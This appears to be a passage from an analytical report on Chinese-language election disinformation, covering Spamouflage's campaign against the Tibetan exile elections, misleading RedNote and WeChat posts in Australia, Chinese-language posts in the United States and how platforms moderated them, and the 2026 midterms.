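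Pictures allow a better comparison of work with and without AI, because Spamouflage had attacked the same politician before. In July 2022 it criticised the Sikyong, Penpa Tsering, and praised his predecessor, using what look like ordinary edited images. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) found some of the same Facebook profiles active again before the final parliamentary vote on 26 April 2026. The new pictures were AI-generated and looked better, but they still drew almost no interest from real users.

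DFRLab identified 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram profiles. They most often claimed that Penpa Tsering was corrupt and hungry for power. He had already won a second term in February and was not on the ballot in April, which suggests that the operators cared more about the reputation of the exile government than about any particular seat. Inauthentic profiles shared one post more than 300 times, but it drew no real reactions. DFRLab suggests this was because they were ordinary personal profiles, not established pages. Many also had Vietnamese, Thai or English names, which would have looked out of place in Tibetan groups.

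The operators did better when they used a genuine dispute. A real Tibetan user's post raising concerns that a member of parliament had falsified his biographical records had started a discussion. Spamouflage profiles shared the post and added unrelated remarks about sectarian conflict and unaccountable spending. A fact-checker could not have just called the result false, because part of it was a voter's legitimate question. DFRLab also found that one of the network's own posts in a Tibet-related group had received some apparently real responses.

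### Reach and response among Tibetans

Tibetan news outlets described the campaign as a failure. *China-linked disinformation campaign fails to disrupt Tibetan elections* (Nyidon, 2026), published by the exile-run news site Phayul, reported negligible engagement. Tibetan Review's *China linked online disinformation campaign targetted the exile Tibetan election* drew the same conclusion. Both articles relied on DFRLab, so they do not independently confirm its findings. DFRLab's engagement findings concern Facebook and Instagram, and Graphika gave no audience figures for Tumblr or X. Nobody has published data on how often the campaign's articles reached private WeChat or WhatsApp groups.

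The voting figures do not show whether Spamouflage affected the election either. Penpa Tsering won outright by the narrow margin described earlier, and about 56% of registered voters took part. The election commission was concerned about the low turnout, according to Phayul's *China dismisses Tibetan exile polls as “institutional illusion” lacking legitimacy* (2026). People may stay at home because they live far from a polling station, expect the incumbent to win or are tired of quarrels among politicians. Without a survey of non-voters, nobody can say whether Spamouflage kept any of them away.

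In *The War Against Tibet's Story* (Tenam, 2026), a former editor of an exile magazine argues that the operators wanted this kind of withdrawal. Before the April vote, he asked Tibetans to check who had published a story and how old the account was, and to report Tibetan articles that "feel off". That last suggestion seems at odds with Graphika's description of the translation as fluent, though a New York analyst and a native reader may mean different things by fluency.

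The exile government also faced a simpler forgery, in which a fake Facebook account posted a document on the Dalai Lama's official letterhead, together with false news about the elections, in a group called Free TIBET Movement. The Central Tibetan Administration traced the content to an article on a Chinese-language website based in Vancouver. The group's administrator apologised and removed the user. Nobody has shown that Spamouflage was involved or that AI produced the document, and copying a trusted letterhead to make a false story more credible does not require a language model.

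### How well AI models write Tibetan

There is relatively little Tibetan text for training AI models, but commercial models could write the language usefully before the 2026 election. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to translate several English tests into Tibetan, citing its "strong Tibetan generation capabilities". The researchers then checked the translations in several stages for meaning, grammar and cultural fit. So a general-purpose model available in 2025 could produce Tibetan good enough to be worth correcting, though perhaps not good enough to publish unread. An operator who can't read Tibetan could not find or correct the errors.

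Few tests would give a more precise answer. The October 2025 survey *Tibetan Language and AI* counted only one standardised test of how well language models understand Tibetan, TLUE, which combines general knowledge and safety questions. *Towards the Roof of the World* (2026) lists newer resources, including 100,000 Tibetan items for training and testing models that write headlines. *TreeProbe* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Tibetan medicine, and its criteria for judging answers included Tibetan grammar and writing conventions.

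None of these tests measures whether Tibetan voters can tell which political articles a machine wrote. A model might use the correct term for a disease and still write about the exile parliament in the wording of Chinese state media, which a reader in Dharamsala would notice at once. A small experiment could settle much of this by mixing articles by exile journalists with AI-generated ones and asking Tibetans of different ages which they would trust or forward.

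### Silencing speakers and discrediting a vote

The network had different aims in the two campaigns, so low view counts matter less in the Canadian one. In Canada the operators targeted individuals, and a few views could be enough if a picture reached Zhang, her acquaintances or an official who might turn against Liu. In the Tibetan campaign they wanted voters to lose faith in their own institutions, and an article that no voter reads cannot do that directly.

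In April 2026 the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the exile election and quoted Medium posts by critical Tibetan bloggers as evidence of discontent. Tenam says Spamouflage planted those posts and that a researcher confirmed this, but he does not name the researcher, so the claim needs better evidence. If he is right, the operators did not need a Tibetan audience, because a newspaper with its own readers could quote the posts as the voice of ordinary Tibetans. This would also help explain why they published in English to influence an election among Tibetans.

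The two campaigns also present AI companies with different problems. Developers can train an image model to refuse sexual pictures of a real person in any language without knowing anything about Canadian politics. A Tibetan article accusing an election commission of ignoring complaints reads like ordinary political criticism, so, as with the invented story about Mei Tan, a company would have to examine the account as well as the request. It would probably also need someone who reads Tibetan.

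## AI-generated video and misleading posts on RedNote and WeChat in Australia

In February 2025, three months before Australia's federal election, a clip on RedNote used AI dubbing to make Peter Dutton, the conservative opposition leader, appear to speak fluent Mandarin in his own voice. The footage came from a real interview in English, in which he explained why he would not display Indigenous flags beside the Australian one at press conferences. Whoever dubbed it added the comment "Peter Dutton vows to abolish the Aboriginal flag if he's elected." Dutton had made no such vow, according to Hui's (2025) report for the public broadcaster ABC, *Chinese social media platform RedNote fuels misinformation concerns in Australian election*.

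The dubbing translated what Dutton had said in English, and the Mandarin lines quoted in SBS's *Voters are being engaged on Chinese social media this election* closely match his words. The falsehood was one sentence that anyone could have typed. The videos of Liu Xin in Canada, by contrast, were entirely fabricated.

Later descriptions of the Dutton clip blur this distinction. RMIT Information Integrity Hub's *The Repost #1* (2025) describes Dutton himself making the vow in Mandarin, which would mean that AI had also invented speech for him. Hui describes the vow as added commentary. *Chinese social media platform RedNote a new battleground ahead of federal election* (2025), a summary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, wrongly treats as misleading the suggestion that Indigenous flags should not appear at press conferences, even though this was Dutton's policy.

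Journalist Marcus Reubenstein, who criticised the ABC's report in *Misinformation in politics* (Pearls and Irritations), guessed that almost no Chinese Australians believed Dutton could speak Chinese. He is probably right, but viewers who know a voice is dubbed may still trust the words, as they would trust an interpreter's. Other posts from the campaign show that AI and falsehood were only loosely connected.

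| Item | AI's reported role | What was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of Dutton on flags | Dubbed him into Mandarin | The added vow to abolish the Aboriginal flag |
| Clip of Dutton on housing | Dubbed him and voiced a hostile commentator | It blamed his side of politics for the housing crisis, which is largely a matter of opinion |
| Video from a Chinese-language media outlet | Voiced the presenter | No false claim reported |
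| Post saying Dutton had told Chinese Australians to leave the country | None reported | He had been criticising people at an anti-Israel protest |
| Post showing arrests in shopping centres | None reported | It claimed that police were arresting temporary migrants |

The creator of the flag clip took it down, while the housing clip stayed up. Dubbing software that refused to imitate Dutton's voice would have prevented both clips, but it would also have prevented his own campaign from dubbing him accurately. It would not have prevented the last two posts.

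Deepfakes were a small part of the campaign overall. A deepfake researcher told RMIT's fact-checkers that he had seen fewer than he expected. In a separate project, volunteers flagged only 5% of the posts they reviewed as "altered media", a category that includes deepfakes. That project did not focus on Chinese-language apps, so its figure is weak evidence of how common deepfakes were on RedNote.

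### Migration fears and who profits from them

The most detailed evidence about the Chinese-language campaign comes from RECapture, a project led by Fan Yang at the University of Melbourne with colleagues at Monash and Deakin universities. The team collected about 5,000 posts and advertisements about the 2025 election. It classed 280 posts and 941 advertisements as disinformation, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by two team members (*Disinformation as a Vibe in Content Directed at Chinese-Australian Audiences*, 2025).

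Together those items make up about a quarter of the collection. The share of false content that Chinese Australians saw may differ, because a post with ten readers counts as much as one with 20,000. The count of 941 advertisements is also hard to interpret. In an article republished by Asia Times, the team reported 645 advertisements from Liberal, Labor and independent candidates on WeChat between October 2024 and April 2025, so the 941 must include other advertisers, other platforms or repeat placements. Neither source gives a count of AI-generated items.

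The researchers defined disinformation as deliberately misrepresenting policies and manipulating political speech to influence voters. Many of their examples, described in an article republished by Information Age, concern immigration. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in a speech that his Labor government had a "balanced" immigration ratio. A RedNote post distorted this to suggest that Labor was granting everyone an amnesty, and called it good news for Chinese people. Many commenters complained that Labor favoured humanitarian migrants over wealthier ones.

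On WeChat, the Chinese-language outlet AFN Daily claimed that Labor had naturalised 12,500 people, most of Indian origin. The article played on fears that Indians were gaining ground at the expense of Chinese migrants, and repeated a claim that the immigration minister, Tony Burke, had already rejected. It drew 28,400 clicks in a day. Readers had to scroll past four advertisements, one for a Liberal candidate. Campaigns usually buy such space through media companies, so the candidate may not have seen or approved the article.

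Migration agents had an even more direct reason to frighten readers. One RedNote video suggested that Burke was keen to cancel visas. Its caption urged viewers to apply for permanent residency before the rules tightened, and a migration agent's sales pitch followed. In 9News' *How the election may be swayed by an app*, Yang said a "significant amount" of the misleading content was commercial, and named migration, property and education agencies as important sources. The same report describes a WeChat article, viewed over 20,000 times, that used stories about deportations from the United States to claim that tens of thousands of Chinese people might be deported and that both major Australian parties supported this.

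Some of the material had a factual basis. RECapture cited the revival of a visa for people investing at least A$5 million as a possibility that posts had exaggerated. But The Guardian reported that a migration agent had uploaded a video, since deleted, in which Dutton, the opposition leader, told her he would restore the "golden ticket" visa. An agent who advertised its return could have been repeating what Dutton had said.

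*This election, disinformation is swirling on Chinese social media* (The Conversation, 2025) concludes that commercial and domestic political interests were driving disinformation in the election. The evidence for commercial interests is good where a post ends with a sales pitch, but weaker for the Dutton flag clip, whose creator the published accounts do not identify. The claim about political interests also needs some care, because the researchers said that political parties were not behind the cases they described, although party material did circulate in altered or incomplete forms. For example, Labor's attacks on Dutton's health policy spread on RedNote without the required statement of who had authorised them.

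### Concern about foreign interference

In 2023, a Senate inquiry chaired by the Liberal senator James Paterson warned that foreign actors were using social media to threaten diaspora communities and interfere in elections. It described TikTok and WeChat as potentially the country's biggest security risks, according to The New Daily's *Social media giants on notice over foreign cyber threat* (2023). Tan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that WeChat disputed its portrayal. When the ABC asked Paterson about RedNote in 2025, he said that authoritarian states were skilled at using social media to influence politics.

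Many of the accounts that posted misleading claims about Australia were in China. Yang told SBS that immigration and education agencies ran some of them and stirred up anxiety to make money from the traffic. An account's location in China is therefore weak evidence of state involvement. The person who posted the claim that Dutton had told Chinese Australians to leave was a mortgage broker who divides his time between China and Sydney.

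Robbie Fordyce, a co-leader of RECapture, said the team had found no evidence of a coordinated campaign to manipulate RedNote for political purposes, apart from the effect of China's rules on what people may discuss. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out such a campaign. Yang acknowledged that the team could not tell whether one person or an organisation ran a given account. RECapture had only what it could see on the apps, whereas Canadian officials had intelligence reports when they linked a WeChat account to the Chinese state.

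In the Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce* (2025), a group of federal agencies said it had no information indicating that reported campaign activity linked to a community association was foreign interference. The statement answered that one allegation and did not concern the RedNote posts.

Paterson's committee considered what Beijing could do with apps under its jurisdiction, while RECapture examined who seemed to be posting during one campaign. A government could reasonably prepare for the risk from Beijing while accepting that migration agents caused more of the trouble in 2025.

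### The 2023 Voice referendum

RECapture's researchers had already found a domestic campaign on WeChat in 2023. On 14 October that year, Australians rejected a proposal to add an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice, to the constitution. Yang, Heemsbergen and Fordyce (2025), in *Contextualizing critical disinformation during the 2023 Voice referendum on WeChat*, analysed 262 articles, 20 short videos and 2,715 comments. A bilingual researcher had checked 135 Australia-based accounts daily and saved relevant material.

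Most of the articles took no side, though 52 explicitly supported a No vote. The videos drew far more discussion, with 2,582 of the comments, and 91.7% of those favoured No. Videos supporting No averaged 4,447 shares, compared with 359 for videos supporting Yes.

The researchers examined one video by David Chu, a Liberal Party member and referendum volunteer who ran an account about everyday life in Australia. Speaking calmly on a park path, he told viewers that the Voice would be an unprecedented fourth constitutional body, although it would only have given advice. He said it would place Chinese migrants below both Indigenous and white Australians, and compared Indigenous recognition to the privileges of the Manchu elite under the Qing dynasty. Users reposted the video more than 10,000 times within 24 hours. Its appeal depended on history that many Chinese viewers would have learned at school,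 and it did not require AI.

The study is good evidence of which arguments circulated and how a local campaigner adapted them to his audience. Its averages are less reliable, because a single hit like Chu's can shift them a lot in a sample of 20 videos. The comments are a poor guide to how people voted. Yang and colleagues cite separate research showing that ethnic Chinese voters leaned towards Yes, the opposite of what the comments imply. They suggest that some of the amplification may not have been organic. Another possible explanation is that angry people comment more, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

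The study also defines disinformation unusually broadly. Its definition includes media strategies that mix truth and falsehood to reinforce racial hierarchies, and it does not try to separate opinion from information, so the comment figures cannot be read as counts of false statements. A sample of Australia-based accounts also could not reveal much about operators abroad, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their vote.

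### Hidden candidates and visible rumours

In 2025, voters who searched RedNote for a candidate could find other people's posts about the candidate but often not the candidate's own account. The ABC confirmed that RedNote had hidden the profiles of Labor, Liberal and independent candidates from search, a practice known as shadow banning. Existing followers could still see the candidates' posts. According to Yang, RedNote did not check other users' claims about Australian policy because it treated them as opinion. If a candidate posted a correction to a rumour, almost nobody who had seen the rumour would find it.

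RedNote could also restrict election content as a whole. On 24 March, four days after the ABC's report, a RECapture researcher found that searches for two Chinese hashtags meaning "Australian election" no longer returned recent posts. This would have made both misleading posts and any replies to them harder to find.

Candidates invited influencers to events, and the influencers posted about them on RedNote. On WeChat, which bans political advertising, Chinese-language media companies charged candidates between a few hundred and several thousand dollars to place advertisements inside articles. Unlike Facebook and Google, neither app has a public archive of political advertisements, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a supporter was paid.

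Both apps prohibit outside automated tools, so researchers have to collect much of the material by hand. For the referendum study, a researcher forwarded WeChat posts to a Telegram group, where a bot extracted the text. The researcher saved the videos one at a time because they had no unique links. The size of RedNote's audience is also uncertain. The ABC put it at over 700,000 monthly users in Australia and SBS at 70,000. The larger number fits better with the statement in SBS News' *Misinformation and disinformation appears rife on non-English social media* that more than half of Australia's Chinese population actively used the app.

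The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) did not monitor RedNote and had no account there. It investigated posts that users referred to it, and in February 2025 it met with WeChat to develop a way of referring election misinformation. RECapture's researchers wanted the AEC to do more. Monitoring would have helped the AEC find advertisements without an authorisation statement, but the AEC would still have had no power to remove the Dutton clip for being false.

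The electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) can stop misleading content only if it concerns the casting of a vote, according to The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026). The AEC could act on a deepfake giving wrong instructions for filling in a ballot paper, but not on one showing the prime minister biting the head off a puppy, an example from a committee member. Pope suggested a legal requirement to label deepfakes but warned that a complete ban might conflict with Australia's implied freedom of political communication. He also feared that judging more claims would expose the AEC to accusations of bias.

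By this test, a false WeChat claim that Cyclone Alfred had cancelled the election was a stronger case for AEC action than most of the immigration stories. The AEC could rebut it at once, as long as someone who read Chinese had reported it.

### China's labels and readers abroad

China already requires the kind of label that Pope suggested. Its rules took effect on 1 September 2025, four months after the Australian election, so they did not apply when the Dutton clip appeared. Inside Privacy (2025) reported that the rules require companies that generate AI content or distribute it online to use both explicit labels, which users can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's metadata.

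WeChat and RedNote began showing labels that week. WeChat required users to declare AI-generated content and banned them from removing or hiding labels, according to Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material*. Enforcement has been inconsistent. In February 2026 RedNote admitted that some AI-generated posts were unlabelled and said it would limit their distribution, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*.

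A clip made in Sydney with a non-Chinese dubbing tool might have no label. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the draft of China's labelling rules exempted services not offered to the public in mainland China. Some Chinese companies also leave watermarks off by default for overseas users, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a review of the first ten months of enforcement. RedNote would then have to detect the dubbing itself. The review found that platforms miss AI-generated videos and wrongly flag human work, and that tools for removing watermarks are common.

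It is unclear what a reader in Australia sees when a post keeps its AI label. RedNote introduced separate terms for foreign users in December 2025, but Chinese and foreign users still seemed to see the same content the following spring, according to *Rednote Draws a Line Between China and the World*. That makes it plausible that labels appear abroad too, but there is no published test. A simple one would compare the same labelled clips on phones registered in China and Australia.

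Even a perfect "AI-generated" label would have been of limited use on the Dutton clip. Viewers would have learned from it that he did not really speak Mandarin, which most of them presumably knew, but not which sentence was false. The same label would have applied to an accurate AI dub. A link to the original interview with Chinese subtitles would have been more helpful.

### The elections of 2026

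Public evidence from Australian elections in 2026 concerns Facebook more than Chinese apps. In April, an AFP report published by The Star, *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026), described Facebook pages managed from Vietnam. The pages promoted AI-generated articles about Australian politics, including invented remarks by right-wing politicians, on websites built to make money. In November, during Victoria's state election campaign, a Facebook operation claimed that Jacinta Allan, whom it described as the state's premier, had called for Anthony Albanese's removal. *Disinformation pages invent feud between Anthony Albanese and Jacinta Allan* (Elmas, 2026) pointed out that she had not, and that she was no longer premier.

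There are no comparable public findings about RedNote or WeChat in these elections. According to the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *EIAT Board advice to the Electoral Commissioner on the 2026 Farrer by-election* (2026), government agencies reported no interference that had compromised the vote in that federal by-election. A few misleading videos could still have circulated without compromising the vote. The Vietnamese pages show that AI-generated political articles can be a business for people with no evident stake in who governs Australia. A migration agency could use the same method to produce Chinese-language articles about visa rules, which could bring it clients as well as clicks.

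## Chinese-language election posts in the United States and how platforms moderated them

Right-wing Chinese American influencers produced a large share of the misleading Chinese-language content in the United States, whereas Australian researchers traced much of the content they studied to migration agents and local campaigners. Chinese for Affirmative Action, a civil rights group in San Francisco, recorded 628 false or misleading items between 10 June 2023 and 29 July 2024, which it describes in *Conspiracy Theories, Lies, & A.I* (2024). The items had 11.6 million views in total. Of the 628, 228 were directly about the 2024 presidential election, and these had 4.05 million views.

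The group runs a Chinese-language fact-checking site called PiYaoBa, which means "let's fact-check it". Its staff followed trending topics and watched over 150 accounts they had already identified as spreaders of false claims. They recorded an item only if it had at least 2,500 views on the platform where they first saw it and had spread to another platform. They counted very similar content only once, even if it also appeared elsewhere.

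Chinese for Affirmative Action, which describes itself as progressive, set up PiYaoBa to combat right-wing disinformation. Its finding that most of the content leaned right therefore partly reflects what its staff were looking for, although the group said it also monitored false claims that favoured Democrats. The categories are also broad. The largest, with 27.9% of the election items, is "supporting Trump and Republican policies", which is not in itself false. One post in the collection combined the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election with the opinion that only Donald Trump's return could end the chaos in the world.

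### Where the posts appeared and where monitors could look

The best-known result is that X had overtaken WeChat. The percentages refer to the 228 election items, not to all 628.

| Platform | Share of election items | Average views per item | Approximate share of recorded views |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 48% | 26,320 | 69% |
| WeChat | 25% | 18,590 | 25% |
| Telegram | 18% | 2,640 | 3% |
| YouTube | 9% | 5,690 | 3% |

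During the 2022 midterm elections, the group found 54% of such content on WeChat. It gave two main reasons for the later shift toward X. Elon Musk loosened moderation and restored banned accounts after he bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. Many Chinese-language influencers also moved to X to escape WeChat's censorship, and those who stayed on WeChat often cited posts from X.

These shares are hard to interpret because PiYaoBa counted each item only under the platform where its staff first saw it. A false story first seen on X would count for X but not for WeChat, even if a WeChat official account copied it and readers forwarded the article to 500 family chats. Every item had spread to at least one other platform, but the group did not report which ones, so the share of election items that reached WeChat could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

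The 2,500-view threshold also favours public posts. The WeChat figures include group-chat messages, which have no public view counter. The group named WeChat's closed design and censorship as obstacles to its work.

Private chats were just as hard to see in 2022, so that problem alone cannot explain the fall from 54% to 25%, and something probably did change. But if staff followed influencers from WeChat to X, the fall reflects where influencers published, and their readers may have stayed on WeChat. The figures are decent evidence of where known accounts first posted false claims but weak evidence of where Chinese Americans read them.

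### Translated claims and claims made for Chinese readers

Much of the content on X was translated directly from English, including the claims that Biden had opened the border so that migrants could vote for Democrats and that his government was secretly flying in hundreds of thousands of migrants. The group did not count how many items were translations.

Influencers also adapted claims to their readers' history. They warned that the United States would become a "one-party country" if Biden won, a warning that means more to readers who have lived in one. They told immigrants who had waited years for visas that undocumented migrants were getting work permits ahead of them. Critics in English called Kamala Harris a "childless cat lady", while Chinese-language posts called her "Black Chicken", using a Chinese slang term for a sex worker.

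One influencer called pro-Palestinian students "Ha wei bing". Global Voices (2024) explained that the phrase echoes "Hong wei bing", the Red Guards of China's Cultural Revolution. A moderator who read only the English translation, "pro-Hamas soldiers", would see an insult to protesters but miss the comparison with a movement that some readers' families had suffered under.

The documented role of AI was small. Chinese for Affirmative Action wrote that AI-generated disinformation was shaping elections "with unprecedented power", but it gave no count of AI-generated items and described only a few. The main one was a picture of a smiling Trump at a cookout with Black supporters. Chinese-language users forwarded it with comments that the mainstream media were hiding his popularity among Black voters. Global Voices reproduced an English post that openly called the picture AI-generated, so the deception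 lay partly in the comments added to it. PiYaoBa traced a rumour that McDonald's was leaving California to content farms, which are sites that churn out articles for advertising money. It suspected that AI had written the rumour. Influencers may have used AI to translate posts, but nobody has shown that they did.

### Reviewers who can read the post

On X, Facebook and YouTube, software scans public posts and passes some of them to human reviewers. X's *DSA Transparency Report* states that the company's reviewers can cover "multiple languages". How well this works in a given language depends on whether the software recognises a suspect post and whether a reviewer on duty can read it.

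The best staffing figures come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared these numbers, from 2023 and 2024, with estimates of how much users posted in each language. On X, Spanish had about 7% as many moderators as English for the same amount of content. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 7.5% of the English level on X, compared with 55% on YouTube.

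A low ratio matters less if there is little harmful content to review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) accounted for this by estimating the share of hateful tweets that Twitter's reported staff of late 2023 could have reviewed, which ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German. These estimates assume that 31% of moderation work concerned hate speech. False election claims may be harder to judge than slurs because a reviewer has to know the facts as well as the language.

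Chinese is not an official EU language, so platforms can leave it out of their transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The companies published their first reports in a common format in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The common format makes the reports easier to compare but does not require platforms to disclose how many moderators read Chinese. The figures for Spanish are also an imperfect guide to the United States, because a moderator hired for Spain may know little about voting in Arizona.

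Facebook sometimes dealt with a shortage of reviewers by machine-translating posts into English. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath took four borderline Chinese posts from a leaked 2022 company document. They asked 88 people in Taiwan to judge the original posts and 175 people in the United States to judge Facebook's translations, which rendered a phrase meaning "You go die" as "Monkey". The two groups differed significantly on whether the posts broke the platform's rules.

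Translation probably caused some of that difference, but Americans and Taiwanese may also disagree about what is offensive. Showing a third group an accurate English translation would have separated the two causes. Machine translation has also improved a lot since 2022, so "Monkey" is a poor guide to what a reviewer would see today. Even with a better translation, the reviewer would not learn why "Ha wei bing" is a loaded phrase.

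### Fact-checkers and user-written notes

Until 2025, Meta paid independent organisations to check claims on Facebook and Instagram in the United States. When they rated a post false, Meta showed it to fewer people and attached the fact-check. The US programme ended on 7 April 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta ends fact-checking program in favor of Community Notes* (2025). Meta still runs fact-checking in other countries, where partners focus on the languages and countries they cover, according to its *Our approach to misinformation*. Chinese speakers in the United States now depend on Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and rate. These notes do not reduce a post's reach.

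Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) lists Chinese among the six languages included from the start, with English, Spanish, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. Notes in each language still depend on users writing them. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* reported in September 2026 that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of AFP, a news agency, had checked since April 2025 had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims of voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the old US programme. Both statements can be true if users write notes about different posts from those that professionals check. The overall percentages don't show how often Chinese or Spanish posts received notes.

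X publishes its Community Notes, so outsiders can count them by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, examined 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025, a period that includes the presidential election. About 62% were in English and 9% in Spanish. Fifteen languages, including Serbian and Hebrew, had more than 1,000 notes each, but Chinese did not.

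Most notes never appear under a post. X publishes one only when enough raters who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful. This stops one political side from voting its own notes through, but it requires enough raters on each side. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language may have too few raters even if their views are varied. X uses easier rules for smaller languages, but among languages with 100 to 999 notes, an average of only 7.3% were published, and 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had none published.

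At that 7.3% rate, even 1,000 Chinese notes would have produced only about 73 visible ones in ten months, across all subjects and countries. English had about 32,000 and Spanish about 5,700. X is blocked in mainland China, so it has fewer Chinese-speaking users than the number of Chinese speakers suggests, and Stewart and colleagues had no figures for posts in each language. Their software may also have mislabelled some notes, and an English note can appear under a Chinese post. Even so, Chinese-language notes are unlikely to have corrected more than a small fraction of the false posts on X.

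The end of Meta's US partnerships could also weaken notes, because Meta has been one of the two largest sources of income for recognised fact-checking organisations. Only 3.2% of the notes on X linked to such an organisation, but 12.7% of those were published, compared with 8.1% of the rest. Volunteers writing in Chinese need sources that their readers can understand, and PiYaoBa's 232 detailed articles could help.

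### Audits in English, Chinese and Spanish

Researchers could compare moderation across languages directly by choosing one false claim, such as the one about secret flights of migrants, and finding English, Chinese and Spanish posts of similar age and popularity that repeat it. They would then record which posts the platform labeled, added a note to or removed, and how long each step took. No published audit seems to have done this for the three languages. Chinese for Affirmative Action asserted that warnings appear mostly on English-language content, but did not publish a comparison.

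In the closest test, described in *Lost In Translation*, Bradshaw and McCain (2022) took English posts that platforms had already labelled and changed the language of the app or site to see what happened to the label. Their results for labels about the 2020 US election, correct as of December 2021, varied widely.

| Platform | Election label with Chinese settings | Election label with Spanish settings |
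|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Translated | Partly translated |
| Twitter | In English | In English |
| YouTube | Hidden | Translated |
| TikTok | Translated | Translated |

YouTube's result is the most worrying. People who could follow an English video but preferred Chinese menus did not see a warning that YouTube had already decided to show. YouTube could have prevented this without Chinese-speaking reviewers by displaying the English label when a translation was missing, as Twitter did. The test is now old, and it does not show whether platforms would have found the same claim in a Chinese post.

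Before the 2026 midterms, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, put the same election questions to six chatbots in English and Spanish. About three in ten English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong, compared with 45% of Spanish answers, according to *Voters Confront Flood of AI Misinformation Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms* (Padmanabhan, 2026). Separately, Meta's chatbot twice gave a Spanish speaker the wrong election date. The institute's comparison did not include Chinese. It also measured mistakes in answers to honest questions, not the moderation of false posts, but a voter who asks a chatbot to check a rumour could encounter both problems.

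### The November 2026 midterms

Hardly anyone had investigated WeChat before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* (Cook, 2026). Sarah Cook, who writes a newsletter on China's media influence, published the article five days before the vote. WeChat does not disclose its number of US users, but Cook cites an estimate of about 1.5 million a month. Many of them live in California, New York and New Jersey, which had few close races. Texas had a closely watched Senate race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico, but Cook found no public information about what WeChat users were reading about it. The most relevant new research was 20 interviews with Chinese Texans, conducted before the 2022 midterms.

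Cook thought that most political misinformation on WeChat was probably ordinary partisan content, and she did not claim that Beijing was interfering there. But she worried that Chinese officials could do so unnoticed, perhaps to defeat particular critics rather than to decide who controlled Congress. She listed several candidates who had served on congressional bodies that scrutinise China, including Dan Sullivan in Alaska and Zach Nunn in Iowa. The stories about Kenny Chiu in Canada make such targeting plausible. However, the candidates she named were not running in the states where most WeChat users live, so a similar campaign might have reached few of their voters.

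Cook also wrote that public reporting had not identified visible Chinese activity aimed at the 2026 elections. The next day, Graphika's *The #Americans* reported such activity by accounts on X linked to the pro-China Spamouflage network. Some posed as American voters. The operators had replaced an account that X had removed, used four other accounts to promote a conservative persona with 14,700 followers, and taken over or bought a Philippine culture page with more than 200,000 followers. They posted on both sides of American politics and questioned whether US elections were honest. Graphika mentioned one AI-generated video. Most engagement came from within the network, but the replacement account also regularly drew real users.

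None of Graphika's key findings concerns Chinese-speaking voters. The posts it described were in English, though some contained the wide punctuation marks that a Chinese keyboard produces, a clue only to who typed them. Some of the accounts had previously attacked the exiled businessman Guo Wengui and the Falun Gong spiritual movement, both familiar subjects in the Chinese diaspora, before switching to American politics. The nearest known example of Chinese-language output that year was on another subject. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a network likely based in China asked ChatGPT for posts in English and Chinese while campaigning against US data centres and targeting overseas Chinese.

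Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, told Tang that Spamouflage is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". Its operators might find it easier to pass as Chinese American voters writing in Chinese. Graphika's findings cover X, so they do not show whether anyone tried this on WeChat. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any interference in US elections.

Monitoring had become harder. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), the interviewer Dean Jackson observed that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to track influence operations, and that data from X had become more expensive. Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren had found a cheaper method for X. They studied 11 invented Russian stories about Ukraine's president, most of which contained a word that nobody had used about him before, such as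 "Cartier". They counted the posts containing that word, without collecting them all, and estimated that an average story took up about 8% of the discussion of him on X in its first week.

Researchers could also count Chinese-language posts that use "ha wei bing," a distinctive term comparing the student protesters to the Red Guards. Its share of Chinese posts about the protests would show how far the comparison had spread on X.

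## Political messages in WhatsApp and LINE chats

Anyone with access to X's search can count posts that use a phrase like "ha wei bing", but only the members of a family's WhatsApp chat can search its messages. Researchers therefore ask people what they receive, study public groups, or rely on users who forward suspicious messages to fact-checkers. They have found political falsehoods in diaspora chats with all three methods, but very little content known to be AI-generated.

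### News that people did not ask for

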